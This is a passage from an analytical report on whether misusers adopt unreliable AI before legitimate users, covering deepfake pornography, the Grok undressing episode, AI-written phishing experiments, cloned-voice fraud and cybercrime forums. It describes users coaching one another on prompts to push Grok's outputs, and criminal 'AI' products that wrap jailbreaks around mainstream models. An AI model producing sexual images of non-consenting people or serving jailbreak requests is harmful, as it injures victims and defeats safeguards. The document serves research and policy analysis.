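The researchers looked for sites dedicated to deepfake pornography through Google and forum links, and searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake". The dedicated sites held 13,254 videos and the popular ones 802. The other 622 videos in the count were not pornographic, and came from three smaller video sites and from YouTube channels that published mainly deepfakes.

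This method undercounts harmless deepfakes because it misses a single joke video on an ordinary YouTube channel or a swapped face in a film. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, the researchers also largely skipped the dark web and sites in other languages. They included two sites where some of the videos may have been made without AI. But pornography would fall to half of the total only if there were more than twenty times as many harmless videos as they found. The 96% figure is therefore probably too high, but the conclusion that most deepfakes were pornographic is fairly safe, although it does not show who started making them first.

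### Why visible flaws did not matter

The vast majority of these videos were obvious fakes, according to Fortune (2019). Siddharth Garg of New York University told IEEE Spectrum that people had to suspend disbelief to be convinced by a face swap, which viewers of pornography readily do.

The maker of a fake image can also generate several and keep the best one. In the break-even formula, the failure cost and the checking cost are both close to zero, because he can spot a bad image at a glance and delete it. If only one image in twenty were usable and each took 30 seconds, a usable one would take ten minutes on average. A film studio, however, needs every frame of a shot to look right. A ten-second shot has 240 frames, so if each frame had an independent 99% chance of being good, only 9% of shots would have no bad frames.

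The harm also does not depend on a perfect likeness. DeepNude's paid version still stamped its images as fake, so its developers evidently expected customers to pay for pictures that would deceive nobody. The law professor Danielle Citron, whom Ajder and colleagues quote, describes victims who feel that their bodies are no longer their own and who find it hard to get or keep a job. An image that everyone knows is fake can cause much of this harm.

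Almost all of this harm falls on the victim rather than the maker. In 2017 makers usually worked anonymously, and few places had a law that clearly covered what they did. They could therefore tolerate about as much unreliability in their tools as swindlers who write to strangers can.

### When other users arrived

Hobbyists were making harmless face swaps within three months. Many put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in, and *BLADERUNNER* (2022) cites a story about one of these swaps from the technology site CNET, dated 1 February 2018. In April 2018 the director Jordan Peele and the news site BuzzFeed released a fake video of Barack Obama as a warning about the technology. Ordinary consumers, who needed only a rough likeness for a joke among friends, followed at the end of August 2019, when the Chinese app ZAO let anyone put their own face into a film clip.

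Advertising and film moved more slowly. In April 2019 a malaria charity used a related technique to make David Beckham appear to speak nine languages. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, first shown in January 2020, put volunteers' faces over those of gay people who had fled persecution. A mistake could have exposed someone to violence, but the filmmakers could check every shot before releasing the film.

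Most studios wanted a face that would look convincing on a cinema screen. In June 2020, Disney's researchers presented a method that produced faces 1,024 pixels wide, when popular public tools produced faces about 256 pixels wide. In 2021, Lucasfilm, the Disney company that makes Star Wars, hired a hobbyist whose face swaps many fans preferred to the company's own effects. In late 2024, the film *Here* used AI to make Tom Hanks look decades younger for much of its length.

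These dates give a rough estimate of how far misuse was ahead at each stage of adoption.

| Stage | Sexual misuse | Hobbyists and consumers | Film and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented use | November 2017 | By February 2018 (up to 3 months later) | April 2018 (5 months later) |
| Sustained use | February 2018 | During 2018 (less than a year later) | 2020–21 (2 to 3 years later) |
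| Use at scale | Mid-2019 | Autumn 2019 (a few months later) | About 2024 (some 5 years later) |

The misuse lead, the time from sustained misuse to broad legitimate use, is about a year and a half if ZAO counts as broad use and more than six years if only film and advertising count. The 2024 date for film and advertising is the least certain, because one prominent film does not show that an industry has changed its practice. The date for misuse at scale is also debatable. By mid-2019 a single app had nearly 100,000 users in a month, but deepfakes were still a small part of all image-based sexual abuse. If scale means a substantial part of that abuse, the date would be later, perhaps 2024, and legitimate consumer use would have reached scale before misuse did.

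### Demand or tolerance of failure

Perhaps pornographers adopted deepfakes early simply because they wanted the technology so much. The demand certainly existed before deepfakes did. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) reports that abusers in South Korea had already been pasting women's faces onto pornographic pictures with ordinary editing software, and AI replaced this manual work.

Film studios also wanted face swaps and had spent heavily on replacing faces by older methods, but they waited for better quality. Political operatives had a strong motive too, but in 2019 IEEE Spectrum found that they mostly relied on cruder tricks, such as slowing down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi until she seemed drunk. A political fake has to convince people, and face swaps did not. This comparison suggests that tolerance of failure explains early adoption better than demand does, although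 the evidence is weakened by the fact that a slowed-down video was also cheaper to make and worked well.

Hobbyists could tolerate failure as easily as the pornographers and had the same free code, but they made far fewer videos. Knowable Magazine put celebrity pornography at about 95% of all deepfakes, and most of the rest were jokes such as the Nicolas Cage videos. Tolerance of failure therefore seems to explain who could start early, and demand explains why one group of early users grew so much larger than another. The case supports the claim that misusers adopt unreliable AI before industries that need reliability, but it gives almost no support to the idea that they adopt it before everyone else.

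### What researchers should publish

The sequence also depended on someone turning research into a usable program. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression on video in real time, had existed for three years by 2019, but no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* uses this example to argue that an absence of misuse proves little, since misuse may begin once someone builds a convenient app. Once a tool is easy to use and misusers have found it worthwhile, removing access is very hard. The paper calls this an "access ratchet", and the copies of DeepNude that circulated after its withdrawal fit the description.

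The paper distinguishes two dangers: releasing working software, which helps people with little skill, and publicity, which alerts people to a use they had not thought of. The remedies can conflict. Motherboard's article sent many people to DeepNude, but without such coverage platforms and legislators would have had less reason to act. The paper recommends that researchers consult experts on misuse, develop shared norms and set up institutions to manage releases. It acknowledges that a group that withholds its work may only fall behind one that does not, though delay can give defenders time.

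Some laboratories already kept their code private. Siwei Lyu, then at the State University of New York at Buffalo, told IEEE Spectrum that his group never published any. Keeping laboratory code private would have done little to prevent amateur deepfakes, because the code behind most of them came from an anonymous Reddit user.

### "Nudify" apps and custom image models

After 2019 the tools became faster, and people began using them against private individuals as well as celebrities. "Nudify" apps, the successors of DeepNude, need only one ordinary photograph. One South Korean Telegram chat room had over 220,000 participants and a program that returned a fake within seven seconds, according to *My body is not your Porn*. Victims in South Korea included schoolteachers and 15-year-old girls.

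Image generators that anyone can download gave people another way to make sexual deepfakes, because users can adapt them to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 models adapted this way on two public websites, 96% of which depicted women. Many of the models' descriptions signalled a sexual purpose.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines one of the two sites, Civitai, where users could pay others to make models and images. Of 321 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a model that reproduces someone's face can later be used to make pornography even if the original request wasn't sexual. The sexual share of all requests on the site rose over time, so legitimate demand was not catching up there.

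### Grok, a mainstream product

The largest known outbreak came from a product that already had tens of millions of users. Anyone on Elon Musk's social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly from its own account. Requests to undress women grew in late December 2025 and surged after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

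Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that there were about three million sexualized images, including some 23,000 of children. Its definition covered swimwear and underwear as well as sexual poses. Neither estimate shows how many of the people had consented. For comparison, MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

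Users helped one another work around Grok's poor results. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied a sample of about 500 posts and found users coaching one another on prompts and suggesting changes to Grok's pictures, The Guardian reported. X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests for real people in revealing clothes, but at first these limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

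The Grok case is weak evidence that misuse comes before broad legitimate use, because AI image editing was already an ordinary consumer product by 2026. The misuse reached the scale it did because the tool was free, required no skill, and was built into a social network where the victims' photographs were already posted.

### Nine years to a European ban

Reddit acted within about three months of the forum's opening, but legislators took longer. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to faked ones in July 2019, and California passed its own law that October, almost two years after the forum opened. The United States had no federal law against publishing such images until May 2025. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that this material has persisted despite disruptions from regulation and platforms.

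Until 2026, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could apply to Grok inside X but not to a standalone nudify app, according to Tech Policy Press. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and negotiators agreed on one in May.

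The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, nine years and one month after the Reddit forum opened. It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system for these purposes, or offer one without reasonable safeguards against them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The prohibition on non-consensual material covers only "realistic" material, so some of the crude fakes of 2018 might have escaped it.

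A ban also needs enforcement. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the law already required X to assess Grok's risks, yet none of the company's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December.

### The latest figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, has tracked AI-made material since early 2023. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Video grew faster, from 13 AI videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). These counts include only what analysts found, so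 they depend partly on where the analysts looked, and the true totals must be higher.

Reports from victims are rising too. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The visible flaws of the early years are also disappearing. IWF analysts used to recognise AI images by their overly polished look, but found in 2025 that they no longer could, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

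## Phishing, cloned voices and video-call fraud

Much online fraud begins with phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender and asks the recipient to open a link, give up a password or send money. The fraudster learns whether a message works only when somebody responds, whereas the maker of a sexual deepfake can look at a picture and delete it if it is bad. Fraudsters therefore send a great many messages, each costing a few cents at most.

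### Why an implausible letter can pay

The first message is the cheap part of a fraud. When a stranger replies, someone has to keep up a correspondence, and most of the people who reply will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how this affects the fraudster's choice of targets. Suppose that a share d of people would eventually pay, that each of them brings in a net gain G, and that pursuing anyone else wastes C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

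d > C / (G + C)

This is the break-even success rate for someone who loses only the cost of the attempt if it fails. Herley assumes that online fraudsters face a negligible risk of arrest.

For a mass mailing that needs no follow-up, C is close to zero, so almost any d is enough to make a profit. The "Nigerian" fraud, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune if the victim first pays some fees, requires correspondence with each person who replies. If each correspondence takes $20 of labor and a victim brings in $2,000, the fraud breaks even when about one in a hundred of the people who reply pay.

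Herley argued that this is why the letters are so hard to believe. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. The senders could have claimed to be from anywhere. But a believable letter would also attract careful people, who take up the fraudster's time and then back out. An absurd letter puts them off at the start, and those who still reply are the most gullible.

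This sorting matters more when victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and the fraudster can tell a potential victim from another person 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a potential victim, he profits most by pursuing 82% of the potential victims. If only one in a hundred is, that share falls to 34%, because finding the others would mean wasting time on too many people who won't pay.

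Herley's argument is theoretical, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which letters succeed. The crude letters may come from beginners who can't do better, while a few skilled fraudsters earn more with plausible stories.

### What a model's mistakes cost a fraudster

An AI model's mistakes help a fraudster only if they put off careful people more than gullible ones. A ridiculous story may do that, but a wrong name or a broken link loses both kinds of reader. Even so, if the mistake is in the opening message, the fraudster has wasted nothing else.

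Mistakes cost scammers more later in a conversation. If each of a model's 200 messages has a 1% chance of ending the conversation, only 13% of conversations would reach the end. If one in ten of the targets still talking would pay $2,000, each is worth $200 on average. Hiring a human at $20 per target is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping each one by more than ten percentage points.

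Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud protection, found scam call centers that divide the work between AI and people. Synthetic voices made the first contact or answered a victim's first questions, and then people took over. One product monitored the call and suggested replies to the operator. Cheap labor also slows automation. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labor of trafficked people.

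A model that could handle the whole conversation would change Herley's calculation. If it cut the cost of each correspondence from $20 to 20 cents, the fraudster would need only one in every 10,000 people who replied to pay. He could afford to answer careful people too, and would have less reason to send absurd letters.

Defenders can use the same calculation against fraudsters. Herley suggested wasting fraudsters' time with false victims, which makes real ones harder to find. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI "grandmother" that keeps scammers talking. Like spammers, O2 can tolerate errors by its AI, because a scammer who sees through Daisy just hangs up.

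### Experiments on AI-written phishing

Several research groups have sent phishing emails to volunteers and counted how many opened the link. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people through a university and told them to expect marketing emails. Most of the test emails offered a Starbucks gift card. One group received an existing phishing email, another an email written by GPT-4, and a third an email that people had written using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible, relevant and familiar. The fourth group received an email produced by combining GPT-4 with these rules.

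*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on 101 people. This time an AI agent searched the web for each person's interests, projects and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to write a tailored phishing email, a technique called spear phishing.

| Email | Opened the link, 2023 | Opened the link, 2024 |
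|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The 2023 and 2024 tests were not alike, which weakens the evidence that AI caught up with human experts in a year. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote one general email for its whole group. In 2024 the AI wrote a different email for each person, while the human experts still sent everyone in their group the same text. The groups were also small, with about 25 people each in 2024, so the true rate for the automated emails could easily be from 35% to 73%.

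Another experiment found that AI had matched communications professionals at writing phishing emails by the start of 2024. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside the recipient's organization. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a review of the field, the AI's emails worked as well as the professionals', especially when they used internal information.

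*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a 2026 experiment with 7,700 participants, provides the best evidence on why AI phishing emails improved. Starting with only an email address, the researchers searched the web for its owner and had a model write a personal message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as general ones, whether those were written by a person or a model. The increase therefore came from personal detail, which AI made practical to add to every email.

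Adding personal detail also gives a model more chances to make mistakes, and a mistake can expose the fraud. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) therefore compares emails with four levels of workplace detail, asking people what they would do with each one. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relies on people's opinions, since tricking real targets raises ethical problems. Neither paper can give a success rate to compare with the click experiments.

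In the 2024 test, such errors cost the sender little. The AI agent profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, and each wasted email cost about four cents. In the group with human help, people edited the text of 48% of the emails, but the click rate was only two percentage points higher. Checking the AI's work lets many honest businesses use unreliable AI, but in Heiding and colleagues' model, the time it took cut a fraudster's profit from $66 an hour to $7, at American wages.

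The same model gives the minimum reliability a fraudster needs to break even. It assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136, so a click is worth about $3.20. An email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of labor at Russian wages, so the fraudster breaks even if 4.4% of recipients click. The click rate in the test was twelve times that. But the 2.35% comes from lawful online marketing, because no one has a credible figure for fraud. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

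### AI in real spam

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda looked for AI writing in real malicious emails from 2022 to 2025. They assumed people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

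AI had written only 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. The trade publication Smarter MSP links the slower growth in AI use to the precision this fraud requires, since it usually targets one senior person. That fits the idea that users who can tolerate failure adopt AI first. But these fraudsters also have less to gain from AI, because saving ten minutes on an email hardly matters when the losses reported to the FBI average about $123,000 per case.

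The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that senders used AI mainly to correct spelling and grammar, and hardly changed their methods. If crude writing helped spammers by putting off careful readers, they should have kept it. Perhaps most spam needs no lengthy correspondence, so its senders want as many responses as they can get. Or perhaps, as Herley's critics suspected, many senders wrote crude letters because they could not write better ones.

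### Cloned voices and the Arup call

Fraudsters who imitate a particular person have fewer chances to succeed. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer said software had cloned the voice, although there is little public evidence for this.

The best-known case happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret payment. The employee suspected phishing, but was convinced by a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee then made 15 transfers, which cost the company about $25 million.

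Even this fraud could have failed many times and still covered its costs. If each attempt had cost $100,000 to prepare, one success in 250 would have been enough. But few gangs can pay for 250 attempts. Herley makes this point about fraudsters with small budgets. If someone with $10,000 spends $20 on each target, and one target in a thousand will pay, they have a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. A gang that can stage only five video calls, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. To raise that to 90%, each call would need a 37% chance of success.

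The gang that defrauded Arup seems to have reduced the risk by preparing. Hong Kong police believed that it made the fake videos in advance from public footage, and that the employee hardly spoke with the people on screen. The gang could therefore check and remake the videos before the call. A live fake that answers questions is harder to produce. Group-IB found prerecorded deepfakes on sale for $5 to $50, while live ones were still a niche product.

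Cruder imitations can succeed when there are many targets. In a "distress" scam, a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. The call is short and the victim is frightened, so a rough copy of the voice may be enough. The FBI also describes job applicants who use fake voices in online interviews, sometimes to get into a company's network. Their lips do not quite match the sound, and a cough may come at the wrong moment, but an applicant who is caught can apply to another employer.

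### How much money is lost

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. It labeled 22,364 of them AI-related. These accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
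| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and distress scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share is probably higher, because victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the FBI says many do not. For example, AI wrote 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025, but AI-related cases made up only 1% of the losses. Other errors inflate the share. A victim may mention AI because a swindler promised him an "AI trading robot", and the full loss counts as AI-related even if a model wrote only one message. The figures also can't show whether AI fraud is growing, because the FBI did not use the label in earlier years.

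Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not measure the damage AI has added, because some of the victims would have lost their money to scams written by people. Investment scams and false invoices existed long before language models.

Other official sources report less about AI fraud. UK Finance, which represents British banks, put fraud losses at £1.17 billion for 2024 but gave no separate total for fraud involving AI. Europol, the EU's police agency, assesses threats from AI fraud but does not publish a comparable yearly total.

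### Whether firms or fraudsters came first

Honest users adopted most of these tools first. Google Translate had more than 500 million users by 2016, and eBay was translating listings for foreign buyers by 2014. Machine translation still made frequent mistakes, but a clumsy description of a coat does a shopper little harm. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release, more than two years before the email researchers found AI in half of spam. These dates make the misuse lead for AI writing negative.

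Spammers may still have been the first to hand over most of their writing to AI, since AI is unlikely to have written half of all business correspondence by April 2025. If scale means a large share of an activity, misuse may have reached scale before legitimate use.

Companies also automated customer service early. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month. The assistant could pass difficult cases to a person, much as a scam call center does. Klarna began hiring people for this work again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that quality had suffered.

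A firm's mistakes cost it more than a fraudster's do, because customers know whom to blame, while a fraudster who hides his identity can ignore their claims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discount. Sales calls carry a similar risk. The US telecommunications regulator ruled in February 2024 that the law on automated calls covers AI voices, so a company generally needs the recipient's consent, and a recipient who has not consented can sue for $500 per call. If a call earns 50 cents on average, one such claim per thousand calls would cancel out the income.

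Firms that use AI against phishing have to worry about mistakes too. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. But a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of genuine mail would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 18 through. A company that might lose a customer's order to a false alarm would want a far larger trial before it let the filter delete anything.

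Live impersonation is the only use where fraudsters are clearly ahead of legitimate users. Companies use synthetic presenters in training videos but seldom need to impersonate a particular person on a live call, so there may never be enough legitimate use to measure the fraudsters' lead against.

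## What cybercrime forums show about criminals' use of AI

Spam filters and fraud complaints record only attacks that reach a victim. Researchers learn what criminals try, recommend and give up by reading the online forums where they trade tools, advice and stolen data. Two academic studies from early 2026 searched such forums for discussions of AI, and both found far more curiosity than successful use. These studies are the strongest evidence against the claim that misusers adopt unreliable AI before other people do.

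### Ready-made scripts instead of chatbots

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum posts. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

The team analyzed 3,203 of these discussions by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. A language model had selected 2,603 of the 3,203 by searching for talk of "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from a plain-language description. The other 600 came from random samples. The model's selection was misleading on its own because it consisted mostly of long discussions about programming. The random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

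The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person could run a whole criminal business with AI agents. In "vibercrime", chatbots would let unskilled people write their own tools, but the business of cybercrime would stay much the same. Hughes and colleagues saw only faint signs of the first, and thought that even the second might overstate what had happened so far. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw, and no market for AI agents that manage hijacked computers or cash out the proceeds of crime.

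Beginners got little from AI coding tools and preferred scripts that other people had already written. This seems to count against the claim, since a beginner loses little when a program fails. But that is little help to beginners who can't fix the program, and running it shows them only that it failed, not why. One forum user warned that people who don't understand code will struggle even to ask the chatbot for a repair.

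Experienced programmers on the forums said AI saved them time, but mostly in their legal jobs and hobbies. One user had tried ten scripts for listing his emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. If the same people use AI at work but not for crime, lack of skill or access cannot fully explain the difference. They may also be more willing to talk about legal work.

### Search spam, bots and romance scams

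AI became popular among people who already made small sums from automated schemes. Search spammers fill websites with cheap text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed partly on the AI summaries Google had put above its search results. Many responded by producing more pages. If a page that once earned $2 a month now earns 40 cents, a spammer needs five times as many pages for the same income, and only a machine can write them cheaply enough. One user suggested copying a directory of local doctors and having a model turn each entry into sentences, to produce hundreds of pages.

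Spammers and people who ran social-media bots had little to lose from a failure, but the platforms' defenses gave them reason to take some care. Google may rank a site full of poor text lower, so some spammers wrote a paragraph themselves and asked ChatGPT only to expand it. People who ran bots added random delays so that the platforms would not detect and ban the accounts.

Romance scammers used AI to write messages, make pictures and clone voices. One described answering victims with a cloned voice in real time, and occasionally making a deepfake video call. Others said a complicated question could easily expose an automated correspondent. Some moved away from automation and offered fewer customers more personal attention at a higher price, because people had grown suspicious of bots. A few complained that lonely customers were leaving them for ordinary chatbots.

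Most of these users relied on mainstream products. Discussion of AI-written articles surged soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think it probably declined because the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed advice. Spammers therefore adopted AI early, but honest bloggers and marketers had access to the same chatbot from the same day, and nothing in the forums suggests that the spammers were ahead of them.

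### Why criminals innovate less than companies

To explain why AI spread in some schemes and not others, Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage account of how a crime grows. The account comes from *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs with the same practical problems as founders of technology companies. Search spam illustrates all six stages.

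| Stage | Example from AI-written search spam |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Search engines supply visitors, and advertisers pay for them |
| Barriers to entry | Writing takes time and skill, which chatbots reduce |
| Pathways to scale | Generated text fills ready-made website templates |
| Bottlenecks | People still have to edit the text by hand |
| Weak defenders | Varied text is harder to recognise as automated |
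| Saturation | More pages compete for fewer visitors |

A new tool makes a large difference only if it removes what limits the crime. In much cybercrime, criminals can buy or copy the code, so they have more trouble with administration, customers and getting the money out than with programming. The forums contained almost no discussion of AI agents that could do those other tasks.

Criminals also have less money for experiments. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, introduces *Silicon den* by saying that cybercriminals run technology start-ups with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They cannot raise venture capital, so they pay for new products out of profits. Hughes and colleagues add that no institution protects a criminal's new idea from predatory rivals, that useful information spreads poorly, and that police action and well-paid lawful jobs take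 talented people away. Criminals therefore rarely invent technology, though they are good at adapting technology that companies have already got working.

Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear if companies succeed in using AI agents commercially. Broad legitimate use would then come first, which is the reverse of the order the claim predicts. Their reasoning is most convincing for tools that are expensive to develop. It applies less well to sexual deepfakes, which spread from one anonymous user's free program.

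### Doubts on the more exclusive forums

For the second study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal websites. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Almost half came from XSS and Exploit.in, two forums that admit members by invitation or after vetting. The researchers judged that about a third of the conversations showed a high level of technical skill.

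They interpreted the threads using Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, people hear of an innovation, form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and confirm or reverse the decision. They adopt an innovation sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, suits their needs, is easy to understand and try, and has visible results. Rogers calls the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters. The early and late majorities follow, with 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards.

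Dupont and colleagues concluded that in early 2025 criminals were still only curious about AI and experimenting with it, and that its use was confined to a small core of innovators. These innovators had more ideas for fraud than for malware. They discussed chatbots that fraudsters could use to rehearse scams, and AI agents that could negotiate with victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays.

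Many of the doubts were about quality. Forum users said that AI code was full of mistakes and that a model could lose track of what they wanted to build. One experienced user said AI-written malware had worked in hundreds of cases, but only for people who were already skilled. He then wondered whether he was just defending his job.

Limited hardware and subscription prices were also obstacles. When someone asked about training a malware model on a single gaming graphics card, another user estimated it would take months to years. Those who wanted a leading commercial model for less could buy other people's access. One seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each.

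Members also worried about exposure. A user on XSS advised the others to treat every conversation with an AI as if the police had summoned them for questioning. AI products made for criminals were no safer, since the seller might be an undercover officer or might take what the buyer had stolen. In the break-even formula, the failure cost of using AI includes the risk that a company or an informer is reading the prompts, a risk the criminal runs even when the AI's answer is perfect.

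Dupont and colleagues left out discussions of AI-made pornography and non-consensual sexual images, explaining that these came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to the spread of innovation in cybercrime. The choice suits a study of hackers, but it excludes the misuse that best supports the claim about early adoption, because a failed image loses the user almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum user who offered AI nudes of any woman for $1 a picture or $75 for 90 in the second quarter of 2023. The finding that AI was still experimental therefore applies to hacking and fraud, and is not evidence against early misuse in general.

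### WormGPT and its imitators

News reports about criminal AI often featured WormGPT, a chatbot launched in 2023 to answer requests that ChatGPT would refuse. Its creator shut it down that August, but other sellers kept using the name. Dupont and colleagues examined 50 forum threads about criminal AI products, in which members mentioned 27 products. WormGPT came up in 13 threads, while 21 of the products came up only once or twice.

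Most supposed criminal models are mainstream models under another name. *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 article from the security company TrendAI (formerly Trend Micro), describes how researchers followed a web address visible in a demonstration video for BlackhatGPT. They found that the product was an interface that sent OpenAI's model a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around its safety rules. Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that Xanthorox, a later product at $300 a month, probably passed requests to mainstream models such as Google's, although it was advertised as an uncensored model running on its own machines.

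In 2024, the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted on a forum that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to such products but no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully.

Jailbreaking the mainstream models became harder too. After late 2024, forum users complained that a new method usually worked for a week or less. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but these models were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are useful even when people can get around them, because the repeated work makes large-scale misuse less profitable. Safeguards also complicate the comparison with legitimate users, since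 a criminal may give up on AI because of refusals that an honest programmer with the same model and the same tolerance for mistakes never encounters.

### Trend Micro's three laws

In 2024 the security company TrendAI proposed three rules to explain slow adoption: criminals want an easy life, they adopt a technology only if it pays better than their present tools, and they prefer gradual change to complete overhauls. Hilt and McArdle, two of the company's researchers, later called these the "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption" and argued that criminals adopt a technology quickly only when it satisfies all three.

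The second law corrects the simplest form of the break-even calculation, which compares using AI with doing nothing. Suppose that failures cost nothing, a success brings in B, and the present method succeeds at a rate p₁ and costs c₁ per attempt. A new method with cost c₂ is worth switching to only if its success rate p₂ satisfies

p₂ > p₁ + (c₂ − c₁) / B

For example, a free script might work in 10% of attempts, with each success worth $200. An AI tool that takes $20 of extra work per attempt would be profitable on its own if it succeeded more than 10% of the time, but it would have to succeed more than 20% of the time to beat the script. Swindlers and spammers who had no good alternative could therefore start using AI while it was still too unreliable for hackers who already had working tools.

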